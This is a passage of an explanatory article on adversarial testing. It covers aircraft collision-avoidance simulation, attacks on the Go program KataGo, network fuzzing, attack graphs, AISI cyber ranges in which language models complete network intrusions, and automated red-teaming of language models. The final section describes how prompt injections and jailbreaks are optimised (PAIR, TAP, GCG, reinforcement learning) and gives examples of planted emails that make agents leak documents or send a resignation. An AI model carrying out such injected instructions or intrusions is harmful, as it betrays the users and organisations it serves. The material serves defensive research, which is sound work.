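Many of the failures involved the pilot's reaction time. The simulated pilots took five seconds to obey a first instruction and three to obey a later one. In one encounter, the pilot's aircraft and the one he was supposed to avoid crossed in altitude during the first delay, so he began to climb from below it. A reversal of the instruction came too late.

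The three-aircraft runs exposed a design problem. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, telling one to climb and the other to descend. An aircraft that receives conflicting messages from two others normally stays level while they go around it. In some runs all three received conflicting messages, all followed the same climb rate, and none gained vertical separation. The designers already knew about this fault and were working on it, which is good evidence that the search can find real weaknesses, although it did not find a new one here.

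Lee and colleagues also searched for encounters in which ACAS X fails and TCAS does not. They ran two simulators with the same seeds, one for each system, and rewarded collisions under ACAS X while penalising collisions under TCAS. They kept the ten best runs from each of 2,700 starting situations, or 27,000 in all. Twenty-eight of these runs contained near mid-air collisions. When they reversed the roles of the two systems, the number was 39. The runs are not independent, because the 28 came from 10 starting situations and the 39 from 22. The counts of starting situations therefore probably give a better comparison. Both sets of counts favour ACAS X, as do studies based on random sampling.

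This comparison shows designers the drawback of having ACAS X alert later than TCAS. Later alerts reduce unnecessary alarms, but in some of the 28 runs an aircraft was climbing or descending at over 70 feet per second, and the late alert left too little time to respond.

### The worst failure, the likeliest failure and the failure rate

A searcher who minimises robustness looks for the worst failure, while adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely one. Neither gives the probability that the system will fail, which regulators usually want to know. Suppose a system has one fault that causes a collision in 1 encounter in a million, and 1,000 other faults that each cause a collision in 1 encounter in 10 million. The total probability is about 1 in 10,000. Adaptive stress testing should find the most likely fault, but repairing it would reduce the total by only 1 per cent. *Failure Probability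 Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) similarly criticises falsification for tending to converge on a single failure and leave the others unexplored.

Random sampling can estimate the total, but for rare failures it needs a huge number of runs. Importance sampling reduces the number by making failures more common in the simulation and then correcting for the change. If p is the real probability distribution of disturbances and q is the one used in the simulation, the estimate from N runs is

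P̂_fail = (1/N) Σ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] · 1{run i fails}.

The ratio p/q is the weight of a run. Suppose a severe gust occurs in 1 real encounter in 100,000, but the tester includes one in half of the simulated encounters. Each run with a gust then has a weight of 0.00001/0.5 = 0.00002. If 200 of 1,000 runs fail, all with gusts, the estimated failure probability is 200 × 0.00002/1,000, or 4 in a million. Random sampling would take an average of 250,000 runs to produce one failure.

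The estimate can be badly wrong if q was chosen without accounting for some of the ways to fail. Suppose that 1 calm encounter in 10,000 also ends in failure. The true probability is then about 104 in a million, 26 times the estimate. The 500 calm runs will contain no failure about 95 per cent of the time, so the tester will usually have no sign of the error. If one calm run fails, its weight of about 2 raises the estimate to 0.002, about 19 times the true probability. The estimator is unbiased, meaning its average over many repetitions would be correct, but a tester normally has only one set of runs.

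Corso and colleagues recommend checking for large weights, which often indicate a poor choice of q. This check would not help much here, because a weight of 2 is too small to raise concern. They also describe ways to limit the effect of a poor q, such as adjusting q to cap the weights or combining the estimate with one from ordinary random sampling. The ideal q would produce only failures, in proportion to their real probabilities, but building it requires knowing the failure probability in advance.

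Estimating the probability of failure requires finding many different failures. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues that a method for estimating this probability also finds individual failures, and can then identify the most likely of them.

### When the simulator is wrong

A failure found in simulation may never happen in the world. Lee and colleagues' simulator left out the early traffic alerts that ACAS X gives to pilots. Some simulated collisions occurred because a pilot suddenly climbed or dived towards a passing aircraft. They say this is even rarer in reality than their model predicts, because the alerts would have warned the pilot. In another case, it was unclear whether the aircraft could have reached their starting positions. An optimiser may also exploit a bug in the simulator.

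The simulator can also cause the search to miss failures. Its sensors had no noise, and its pilots always obeyed after the fixed delay. A collision caused by a faulty altitude reading or a pilot who ignores an instruction could not occur in these experiments, so the search could not find it. In principle, this seems to me a more serious problem than false alarms, which engineers can at least review.

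Errors in a model's probabilities are harder to notice than missing parts of the model. If the model makes sharp turns ten times too common, every simulated collision may be physically possible, but the search may rank them in the wrong order, and importance sampling will give the wrong total probability. Lee and colleagues report probability densities for their collisions, such as 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ for the crossing during the pilot's delay. They use these densities only to compare how likely the collisions are, and the values are not probabilities of a crash.

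Drivers react to one another, so it is hard to assign a probability to each combination of manoeuvres. In their highway experiment, Du and Driggs-Campbell replaced the probability with a classifier trained on people's judgements of which moments were dangerous. In one of two starting set-ups, the median share of a failing run that broke a published set of driving-safety rules rose from 21 to 32 per cent. The search therefore found crashes with more bad driving in them, but the results don't show how often such crashes would happen. The driving program was also trained in the simple simulator used for the experiment, so the results test the search method rather than any vehicle on the road.

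### Beating a superhuman Go program

Go has no such gap between simulation and reality, because the program plays the actual game. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by surrounding it. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program at the time of the experiments, learned by playing against itself and plays far better than any human. Before each move it searches possible continuations, and the number of positions it visits measures the amount of search.

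Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. The program played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. The researchers had grey-box access, which let them run KataGo's neural network on any position but not read its weights. The program used that network to predict KataGo's replies when planning ahead. It trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo and then against stronger ones, because a program that loses every game learns very little.

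The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo without search, and its training used 0.13 per cent as much computing as KataGo's. A simple rule about when KataGo may pass stopped this attack completely.

Wang and colleagues then trained another adversary against the repaired program. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The adversary won 97 per cent of 1,000 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, well above what it needs to beat the best humans. Increasing the search to 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on good consumer hardware, helped KataGo, but the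 adversary still won 72 per cent of 50 games.

The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it plays Go poorly and loses to amateurs. People can also learn its strategy. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won over 90 per cent of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

### Three attempts at a defence

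KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions, and the original adversary soon stopped winning. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this defence and two others could withstand newly trained adversaries. The second defence alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

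| Defence | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training cost as a share of the target's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022 network) | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| Training on ring positions (May 2024 network) | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Same network | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Same network | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

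The compute figures include training any earlier adversary that the attacker started from. Wang and colleagues estimated that the original attack used 14 per cent of the target's training compute, and Tseng and colleagues revised this to 10 per cent. The percentage in the last row is high mainly because the transformer took little compute to train, at 563 days on one graphics processor. Even without counting the earlier adversary's training, adapting it took about 409 such days, or 73 per cent of the compute used to train the target.

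All the attacks in the table use some form of the ring trick. The differences in shape hardly matter to a human, who can defend by capturing the small group inside the ring first, but KataGo did not generalise from one shape to the next. The transformer result weakens the theory that convolutional networks cause the problem because they process only local patterns. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, since a program that plays only opponents like itself may never learn to correct its evaluation of rings.

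They also found an attack with no ring. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and the rule against repeating a position then prevents it from recapturing. This adversary won 91 per cent of games against the December 2023 network when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but won less often when it searched more.

The defences did make attacks harder. One adversary trained against the nine-round network won 81 per cent of games when the network searched 512 positions per move, but only 4 per cent when it searched 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack takes little compute, so training on a large enough variety of attacks might eventually work.

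KataGo's record comes from positions that good opponents reach. The adversary steers the game into positions that good opponents avoid, so the record is little evidence of how well KataGo plays there. Wang and colleagues chose Go because they expected it to be an unusually difficult target, though they admit that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. The experiments show that a system can be superhuman on average and still make mistakes an amateur would avoid, but they don't show how common such weaknesses are in other systems.

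The main obstacle to training on more attacks is the amount of computing needed to find them. In the nine-round defence, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them. Some searches need less computing. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which looks for varied situations that defeat a trained program and needs no training of its own. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tests models that generate the moves of a board game. One of its attacks plays whichever legal move makes an illegal reply most probable. But an attack that looks only one reply ahead would probably miss the ring trick, because the ring takes many moves to build.

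## Failures in computer networks

An attack on a computer network may need a long series of steps across many machines, but networks can also fail without an attacker. Testers therefore search differently depending on the failure they are looking for. To test one server, they vary the messages they send to it and their order. To test how well the network shares out its capacity, they vary the traffic or the configuration. To test whether an intruder could reach valuable data, they look for a path to it from machine to machine.

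### Sequences of messages

A server is a program that waits for messages and replies to them. A protocol defines the messages' format and the order in which they may come. Under FTP, an old protocol for transferring files, a user renames a file by sending a user name, a password, the file's old name and its new name in separate messages. The server has to store how far the exchange has got, and this stored information is its state.

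A fuzzer that sends one message to a freshly started server cannot find a fault in the code that handles the new name, because that code runs only on the fourth message of a valid sequence. Whatever the fuzzer changes in its message, the server replies that nobody has logged in.

Sending random sequences of messages helps only a little. Suppose the fuzzer has a working user name and password and chooses among 20 well-formed messages. It will pick the right four in the right order once in 20⁴ = 160,000 tries on average. But if it can detect when a message has put the server into a new state, it can build the sequence one message at a time, as a coverage-guided fuzzer builds a password byte by byte. That takes 4 × 20 = 80 tries on average if it always extends its newest sequence. It can then use its remaining tries to alter the contents of the fourth message.

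AFLNet, which Pham and colleagues released in 2020, extends AFL to network protocols. *APFuzz* (2026) describes it as the first grey-box fuzzer for protocols. AFLNet can change bytes in a sequence of messages, and it can also change whole messages, for example by repeating or dropping one. It tries to reach new server states as well as new code. It sends each sequence over a network connection and then restarts the server.

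AFLNet infers a server's state from the status codes in its replies. An FTP server, for example, sends 331 when it needs a password and 230 when the user has logged in. *StateAFL* (2021) points out that someone has to write a parser for each protocol to extract these codes, and that some protocols have none, so the parser must construct a code from other parts of the reply. AFLNet also cannot distinguish two states if the server gives the same reply in both. The StateAFL fuzzer instead infers the state by examining the server's memory.

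Restarting a server does not always restore its original state. As *SnapFuzz* (2022) explains, databases and FTP servers often store information in files, which may remain after a restart. If one run creates a folder, the same input may get an error message on the second run because the folder already exists. A tester who doesn't clean up between runs may be unable to reproduce a crash.

AFLNet is also much slower than AFL, partly because it has to wait between messages. A fuzzer that waits a twentieth of a second after each of four messages can send at most five sequences a second, whereas one that tests a file parser may run a thousand inputs in that time. SnapFuzz removes these delays by intercepting the communication between fuzzer and server, and it also speeds up the server's file access and the cleanup.

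None of this improves the oracle. If a sequence of messages let a user download files without a password, the server would not crash, so AFLNet would miss the flaw, just as an ordinary fuzzer misses the web shop's invoice fault.

### Traffic that a routing method handles badly

A network can also fail by carrying much less traffic than it could. Finding the best routes for all traffic at once can take too long on a large network, so operators use heuristics, faster methods that usually give good results. Microsoft uses one called demand pinning on the network that connects its data centres. Demand pinning sends every small demand (traffic from one place to another) along the shortest path, then optimises the routes of the large demands over the remaining capacity.

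Namyar, Arzani and colleagues (2023) present MetaOpt in *Finding Adversarial Inputs for Heuristics using Multi-level Optimization*. The system searches for the traffic demands that maximise the difference between the traffic a routing heuristic delivers and the most that any routing could deliver.

In one example network, the links from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3 can each carry 100 units. A detour from 1 to 3 through two other points can carry 50. The heuristic pins any demand of 50 or less.

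| Demand | Size | Delivered by the heuristic | Delivered by the best routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| 2 to 3 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| 1 to 3 | 50 | 50, through 2 | 50, by the detour |
| Total | 250 | 150 | 250 |

The pinned demand takes 50 units on each of two links, so it displaces 100 units of other traffic while the detour is unused. The heuristic delivers 40 per cent less traffic than the best routing.

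Let the small demand be s. When s is at most 50, the best routing delivers 200 + s. The heuristic delivers s plus the 100 − s that remains on each link, or 200 − s in total, so the gap is 2s. The gap grows to 100 at s = 50 and drops to zero just above that, because the heuristic no longer pins the demand. A tester who tried demands of 10, 60 and 90 would see a gap of at most 20.

### Turning the nested problem into a single one

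For a general network, let d be the list of demands, OPT(d) the most traffic the network could deliver and H(d) the amount the heuristic delivers. MetaOpt has to

maximise OPT(d) − H(d) over all permitted d.

OPT(d) and H(d) are themselves found by maximising the amount delivered. Standard solvers accept a single maximisation with a list of constraints, but not one with other maximisations nested inside it.

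MetaOpt can let the solver choose the routes for OPT(d) along with the demands, because maximizing the gap already requires choosing the best routes. If the solver could also choose the routes for H(d) freely, it would have the heuristic deliver nothing and report a false gap of 250 in the example. The solver therefore needs a constraint that forces the heuristic's routes to be the best available under the heuristic's own rules.

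One way to write this constraint uses duality, a standard result about optimisation problems. Let a and b be the amounts the heuristic delivers of the two large demands. Neither can exceed 100 − s, the capacity left on its link. Choose any two numbers p and q that are at least 1. Then

a + b ≤ (100 − s)p + (100 − s)q.

The right-hand side is an upper bound on what the heuristic can deliver. By the duality theorem, the most it can deliver equals the lowest such bound, so the two sides are equal only when a + b is as large as possible. With s = 50, both sides are 100 when a = b = 50 and p = q = 1. If a and b are zero, the left side is 0 while the right side is at least 100. MetaOpt can therefore replace "maximise a + b" with the requirement that both sides be equal. The nested problem then becomes a single maximisation with some extra variables and constraints.

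The constraint still multiplies s by p, both of which the solver has to choose, and such products slow solvers down. Namyar and colleagues avoid this by allowing each demand only a few values. If s must be 0 or 50, it equals 50x, where x is 0 or 1, and a standard technique rewrites x times p without a product. The heuristic's calculation remains exact, so any gap that MetaOpt finds is real, but a larger one may exist at a demand value that was excluded. This risk is probably small for demand pinning, because the worst demands they found were zero, exactly at the threshold, or the maximum.

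MetaOpt also divides large networks into clusters. It finds bad demands within each cluster, holds them fixed, and then looks for demands between clusters that widen the gap. The result is again a lower bound on the worst case.

### What MetaOpt found

MetaOpt found a gap of 33.9 per cent for demand pinning on Cogentco, a network of 197 nodes, and a gap of 2.29 per cent on the 8-node SWAN network. These percentages are shares of the network's total link capacity. Measured this way, the gap in the example above is 29 per cent, where the loss of traffic was 40 per cent. No routing can deliver more than the total link capacity, because every delivered unit uses at least one link. The heuristic's loss on Cogentco is therefore at least 33.9 per cent of what the best routing would deliver.

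Size alone doesn't explain the difference between networks. Namyar and colleagues built artificial ring-shaped networks, varied the number of extra connections, and found that the gap grew with the average length of the shortest paths. A small demand that crosses many links takes capacity from many other demands.

A worst case found by search may never occur in real traffic, where few pairs of places exchange data and most large demands are local. When Namyar and colleagues restricted the search to traffic in which large demands travelled at most four links, the gap on Cogentco fell only from 33.9 to 33.4 per cent. This is good evidence that the failure doesn't depend on highly unusual traffic, but the restriction describes only some features of real demands, and MetaOpt doesn't estimate how often the bad ones occur.

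The pattern also suggested changing the heuristic to pin a small demand only if its path is short, which made the gap 12.5 times smaller in one setting. MetaOpt was also used to choose the size threshold below which demands are pinned. To keep the gap near 5 per cent, the original heuristic can pin only demands up to 0.1 per cent of average link capacity, whereas a version that pins only demands with paths of four links or fewer can use a threshold of 5 per cent of that capacity. A higher threshold leaves fewer demands for the slow optimisation.

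A more obvious remedy is to run demand pinning alongside another heuristic, POP, and take the better result. POP splits the demands into random groups and gives each group a share of every link. Namyar and colleagues expected the combination to help a lot because the two heuristics fail on different traffic. But it improved the gap by only 6 per cent, because MetaOpt found traffic that was bad for both, combining small demands between distant places with large ones between neighbours.

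MetaOpt can analyse other heuristics if someone can write them as an optimisation problem or a set of constraints. It found sequences of packets for which SP-PIFO, a fast method for choosing which packet a switch sends next, delays the most urgent packets three times as long as the ideal method would.

### Attack graphs

Penetration testing means trying to break into a network with its owner's permission. To automate it, a tester needs to describe how one foothold leads to the next, which an attack graph does. Each node is a set of privileges the attacker holds, such as an account on one machine, and each edge is a flaw the attacker can exploit to move from one set to another. A flaw may be a programming error, a wrong setting or a poorly protected password.

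Consider a small company with a web server, a backup server and a customer database.

| Flaw | What the attacker must have | What he gains | Why it seems minor alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can get a restricted account on the web server | an internet connection | a position inside the network | the server holds only public pages |
| Any internal machine can read the backup server's settings | a position inside | the database password | outsiders cannot reach this server |
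| The database accepts that password from any internal machine | a position inside and the password | the customer records | it is useless without the password |

A reviewer who rated each flaw separately might leave all three for later, even though together they let an outsider reach the customer records. Repairing any one of them blocks this path, but the choice matters if there are other paths. If a supplier can also connect to the internal network, repairing the web server still leaves the supplier a path to the records, while repairing the backup server blocks both paths.

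The number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of machines. With 20 machines and three levels of access on each (none, user and administrator), there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion. But if an attacker never loses privileges, a planner can avoid examining every state. It starts with the attacker's present privileges, adds whatever they make possible, and repeats until nothing new appears. Each machine's access level can rise only twice, so there are at most 40 gains. Planning is harder when an action may fail or set off an alarm, because the order of actions then matters.

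A planner needs an existing graph of the network's machines and flaws, and it cannot find a path through a flaw that nobody has listed. A real intruder usually starts from one position without such a graph, and has to find out which machines exist and which flaws are usable. Wrong guesses waste time and may expose the intruder. Exploration is therefore slower than planning, but it can find edges that the network's owner did not know about.

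### The Last Ones

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether language models can do this kind of exploration in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for attack exercises. Its best-known range, The Last Ones, has 4 subnets (separate sections of a network) and about 20 machines. The builders arranged flaws in a chain of 32 steps, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups into nine milestones. The model starts with access to the network and has to extract data from a protected internal database. It works alone with ordinary security-testing tools and may use up to 100 million tokens. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

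In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete solution. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps across the ten, which means the other seven attempts averaged about 18. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

In a long chain of steps, small differences in skill have a large effect on the completion rate. If all the steps in a 32-step chain were equally hard and the model had one try at each, it would need a success rate of 96.3 per cent per step to finish 30 per cent of runs, and 98.4 per cent to finish 60 per cent. Real steps vary in difficulty and models can retry, but the average number of steps completed is still a useful supplement to the count of completed runs.

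AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives May results for a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, two equally good models would differ by three or more completions about a quarter of the time. The newer version also solved Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no model had completed before, which is better evidence of improvement. In May, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, though dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* had earlier given 2 of 10.

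Open-weight models, which anyone can download, did less well. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. It got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released less than seven months earlier. A full-length run with GLM-5.2 cost about $46, compared with $85 for the Claude model.

### A network with no planted route

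The Last Ones tests whether a model can find a path that people planted. AISI's later range, Zero Energy, is a better test of finding unknown edges. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026) describes it as the institute's hardest range so far, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route. The range simulates a fictional company's network, which has separate corporate, management and research sections, and the goal is to gain administrative control of the research section.

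| Range | Model | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, May version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, May version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
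| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that an unrelated technical problem cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI had spent five months building the range. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. The five hours in the headline refer to the fastest run.

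Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services from the start, without first breaking into the outward-facing machines, though they had no login details. The results are therefore weak evidence that the models could get in from outside, but much better evidence that they can extend their access once inside. AISI plans to strengthen the isolation and test both starting points.

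The jump from no solutions to nearly perfect results also exaggerates the difference between the models, since a run that fails at the last obstacle counts the same as one that fails at the first. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that average success on the company's own end-to-end attack scenarios rose from 27 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. That is also a large improvement, but it leaves many scenarios unsolved.

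### What changes when someone is watching

The Last Ones has no defenders or defensive software, and a model isn't penalised for actions that would set off an alarm, so it can succeed by trying many things noisily. Suppose a model completes 60 per cent of runs on this undefended range, and that each of the 32 steps on a real network carried a 5 per cent chance of the model being detected and shut out. It would avoid detection throughout the chain only 19 per cent of the time, and its completion rate would fall to about 12 per cent. With a 1 per cent chance per step, the rate would be 43 per cent. Runs on an undefended range can't establish the actual chance of detection, and a model with evidence that it could be detected might also act more quietly.

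Zero Energy only partly narrows this gap. Its machines had automated protection, but no person or program investigated alarms and responded to them. The median run lasted 15 hours, which would give a security team a long time to notice an attack. AISI also switched off one set of Windows protections for technical reasons. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users. The models ran without the safeguards that limit cyberattacks in their public versions.

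The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI's view that the results are "a floor, not a ceiling". This is reasonable for the models' performance on Zero Energy, which a larger budget or better tools could improve. It does not follow for defended networks, because the test's missing defences and the configuration error make the result too favourable to the attacker. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre likewise does not take the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or as evidence that it could evade a capable security team.

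But many organisations have no such team. Help Net Security reports that Haigh thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British companies' networks on their own. He bases this on the security practices his agency commonly finds, which are often weaker than Zero Energy's.

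## Automated red-teaming of language models

A language model is the attacker in AISI's network tests, but language models can also be targets. Developers use automated red-teaming to find out how a model fails before users or attackers do. The search has the same parts as in software and networks, but text is a difficult input space to search, and it is hard to build an oracle for some failures.

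### What counts as a failure

Most of this work looks for jailbreaks or prompt injections. A jailbreak is an attack by the user, who words a request so that the model gives him something its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for a crime. Prompt injections usually harm the user. For example, a stranger hides instructions in an email, and when the user asks an assistant to summarise his unread messages, the assistant follows those instructions and forwards the user's tax documents. Researchers also use the term "direct injection" for cases in which a user's own message overrides the rules set by the company whose product he is using.

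An automated test can often check precisely whether an injection against an agent succeeded. AgentDojo, a public benchmark of simulated office and travel tasks, checks whether the agent did what the attacker wanted, for example whether it sent an email to a particular address. Testing a jailbreak usually requires a judge to decide whether the reply is harmful, and an optimiser may learn to produce prompts whose replies the judge wrongly labels harmful.

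A developer may also worry about behaviour that no standard safety classifier covers, such as a shop's chatbot promising refunds that the shop does not offer. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) describes an attacker that accepts a new goal in plain words. Training the attacker requires no evaluator for that goal, but the tester still needs one to see which attacks worked.

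### Why text is hard to optimise

If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible 20-token endings to add to a prompt, far too many to try. There are also far too many possible pictures to try, but an attack on images can follow the gradient in small steps by changing pixels slightly. An attack on text cannot do this because tokens can only be replaced whole.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) note in *The Attacker Moves Second* that a small change of wording can cause a large and unpredictable shift in a model's behaviour. A prompt that nearly works is therefore a less reliable guide to similar prompts than a nearly adversarial image is to similar images. Nasr and colleagues also write that automated attacks on text have been slow, expensive and hard to tune, and that human experts have routinely outperformed them through trial and error.

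### One loop, several versions

Nasr and colleagues describe most attacks as a loop of four steps. The attacker proposes candidate prompts, scores them on the target, selects the promising ones, and updates whatever produces the next candidates.

| Version | Propose | Score | Select and update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-guided substitution | replace single tokens | probability of a chosen reply | keep the best replacement |
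| Reinforcement learning | sample prompts from an attacking model | reward for success or partial success | change the attacking model's weights |
| Evolutionary search | have a language model rewrite earlier prompts | rating by another model | store good prompts as future parents |
| Human red-teaming | write or edit a prompt | watch what the target does | build on the best attempts |

The simplest automated attacker is a language model that writes test prompts, an approach Perez and colleagues used in 2022. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) says this early work showed that automation was feasible but produced too little variety and used too many queries. A model that writes each prompt from scratch cannot use its failed prompts to improve later ones.

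Later methods show the attacking model how the target replied and ask it to try again. PAIR does this as a conversation, while TAP explores a tree of alternative rewrites. *AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared them on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. Against Llama-3.1-70B both succeeded on 60 per cent, though PAIR used 26 model calls per test case and TAP used 762. The extra calls helped against GPT-4o, where TAP succeeded on 66 per cent and PAIR on 53 per cent. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet neither exceeded 5 per cent, while the paper's own system, which chooses among many attacks using a record of what worked before, reached 28 per cent. All these targets date from 2024, so the rates are mainly useful for comparing the methods.

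### Gradient-guided token substitution

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023, uses the target's weights to optimise a suffix, a short run of tokens added to the prompt. The attacker first chooses a target text t₁, …, t_T that he wants the model to produce, often the opening of a compliant reply. *Claudini* (2026), a paper about improving such attacks, gives the loss for a suffix x as

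L(x) = −Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | c(x), t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁),

where c(x) is the whole input including the suffix. Each term measures how improbable the model finds the next token of the target text, given the input and the target tokens before it.

Suppose the target text has three tokens, with probabilities 0.01, 0.5 and 0.9. Using natural logarithms, the loss is 4.61 + 0.69 + 0.11, or about 5.4. If a new suffix raises the first probability to 0.5, the loss falls to about 1.5, and the chance that the model writes the whole text rises from 0.45 per cent to 22.5 per cent. A tester who saw only one reply to each prompt would probably notice no difference between the suffixes, but comparing their losses shows that the new one is much better.

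To choose the next change, GCG represents each position in the suffix as a list with one entry per vocabulary token, set to 1 for the current token and 0 for all the others. The gradient estimates how the loss would change if a little of another token were mixed in. No real text contains such a mixture, so GCG uses the estimate only to shortlist replacements. It then runs the model on these and keeps the one that lowers the loss most.

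With 20 suffix positions and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about two million possible single-token replacements. GCG tries 512 per step, or about one in 3,900, so even a rough gradient saves a lot of computation. The full attack still takes 256,000 queries over 500 steps to optimise one suffix. Nasr and colleagues consider current gradient attacks on text unreliable and generally recommend methods that work on the text directly.

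### Reinforcement learning and its missing reward

Reinforcement learning trains the attacking model itself. *Learning to Inject* (2026) treats writing an injection as a Markov decision process. The state consists of the attacker's goal, the user's task and the tokens written so far, and each action adds a token. The reward comes only after the victim has read the complete text, and it depends on whether the victim carried out the injected action and whether it also finished the user's task. An outside attacker may be able to observe the injected action but often cannot tell whether the victim finished the user's task.

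A late reward is a problem if success is rare. In Nasr and colleagues' version, the attacker runs a group of 32 sessions on each example, with five tries per session, and sees the output and score after each try. The training algorithm, GRPO, then makes the attacker more likely to repeat what it did in sessions that scored above the group's average. If every session scores zero, none is above average and the attacker learns nothing. With pass-or-fail scoring and a success chance of 1 in 1,000 per session, that would happen in about 97 per cent of groups. Nasr and colleagues therefore gave partial credit, for instance for making the desired text more probable.

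*Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports that two recent methods, RL-Hammer and PISmith, found no successful injection against frontier models and so received no reward to learn from. RL-Hammer failed even though it trains on an undefended and a defended model together, much as the adversary that beat KataGo first practised on weak opponents.

Developers can give their own attackers much better feedback than outside attackers get. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker trained against the company's browser agent. The attacker can send a draft injection to a simulator, which returns the agent's full reasoning and actions, and can revise the draft several times before submitting it. In one demonstration, a planted email made the agent send the user's resignation to his chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office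 reply. OpenAI says some attacks steer the agent through tens or even hundreds of steps.

### Keeping the attacks varied

An attacker rewarded only for success gains little from trying new attacks once it has found one that works. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a trade-off between success and variety in earlier attackers trained this way. Testers want variety because many versions of the same attack reveal only one weakness.

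Evolutionary search can preserve variety by storing the best prompt of each kind rather than the best prompts overall. A search that keeps only its ten best prompts could fill up with near-copies that score 6 out of 10 and discard a quite different prompt that scores 4, even if a few more changes would make that prompt succeed. MAP-Elites, the algorithm Nasr and colleagues used, divides prompts into a grid and keeps the best one in each cell. Their grid sorts prompts by length and by how much they differ from the others, so the unusual prompt has its own cell. A language model rewrites a selection of the stored prompts, and another model rates the results from 1 to 10. But a simpler evolutionary algorithm did almost as well, and Nasr and colleagues doubt that the exact choice of algorithm matters much.

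Variety can also be part of the search objective. In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026) combine harmful requests and tactics collected from the public, using reinforcement learning to choose combinations that are both effective and varied. They report large gains in effectiveness and variety over random combinations. But in *Jailbreak-Zero*, Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) still find trade-offs among variety, coverage of different risks, and fidelity.

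### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues applied these methods to 12 published defences. Many of the original papers had tested their defence on a fixed list of old attacks, or with a general-purpose optimiser on a small budget. Nasr and colleagues instead used adaptive attacks, choosing the methods they thought most likely to break each defence. They used reinforcement learning on four defences, and also used the gradient attack on one of those four. They used search and human contestants on the other eight.

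| Defence | How it works | Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | marks the text that the model should trust | search | above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | search | above 95% |
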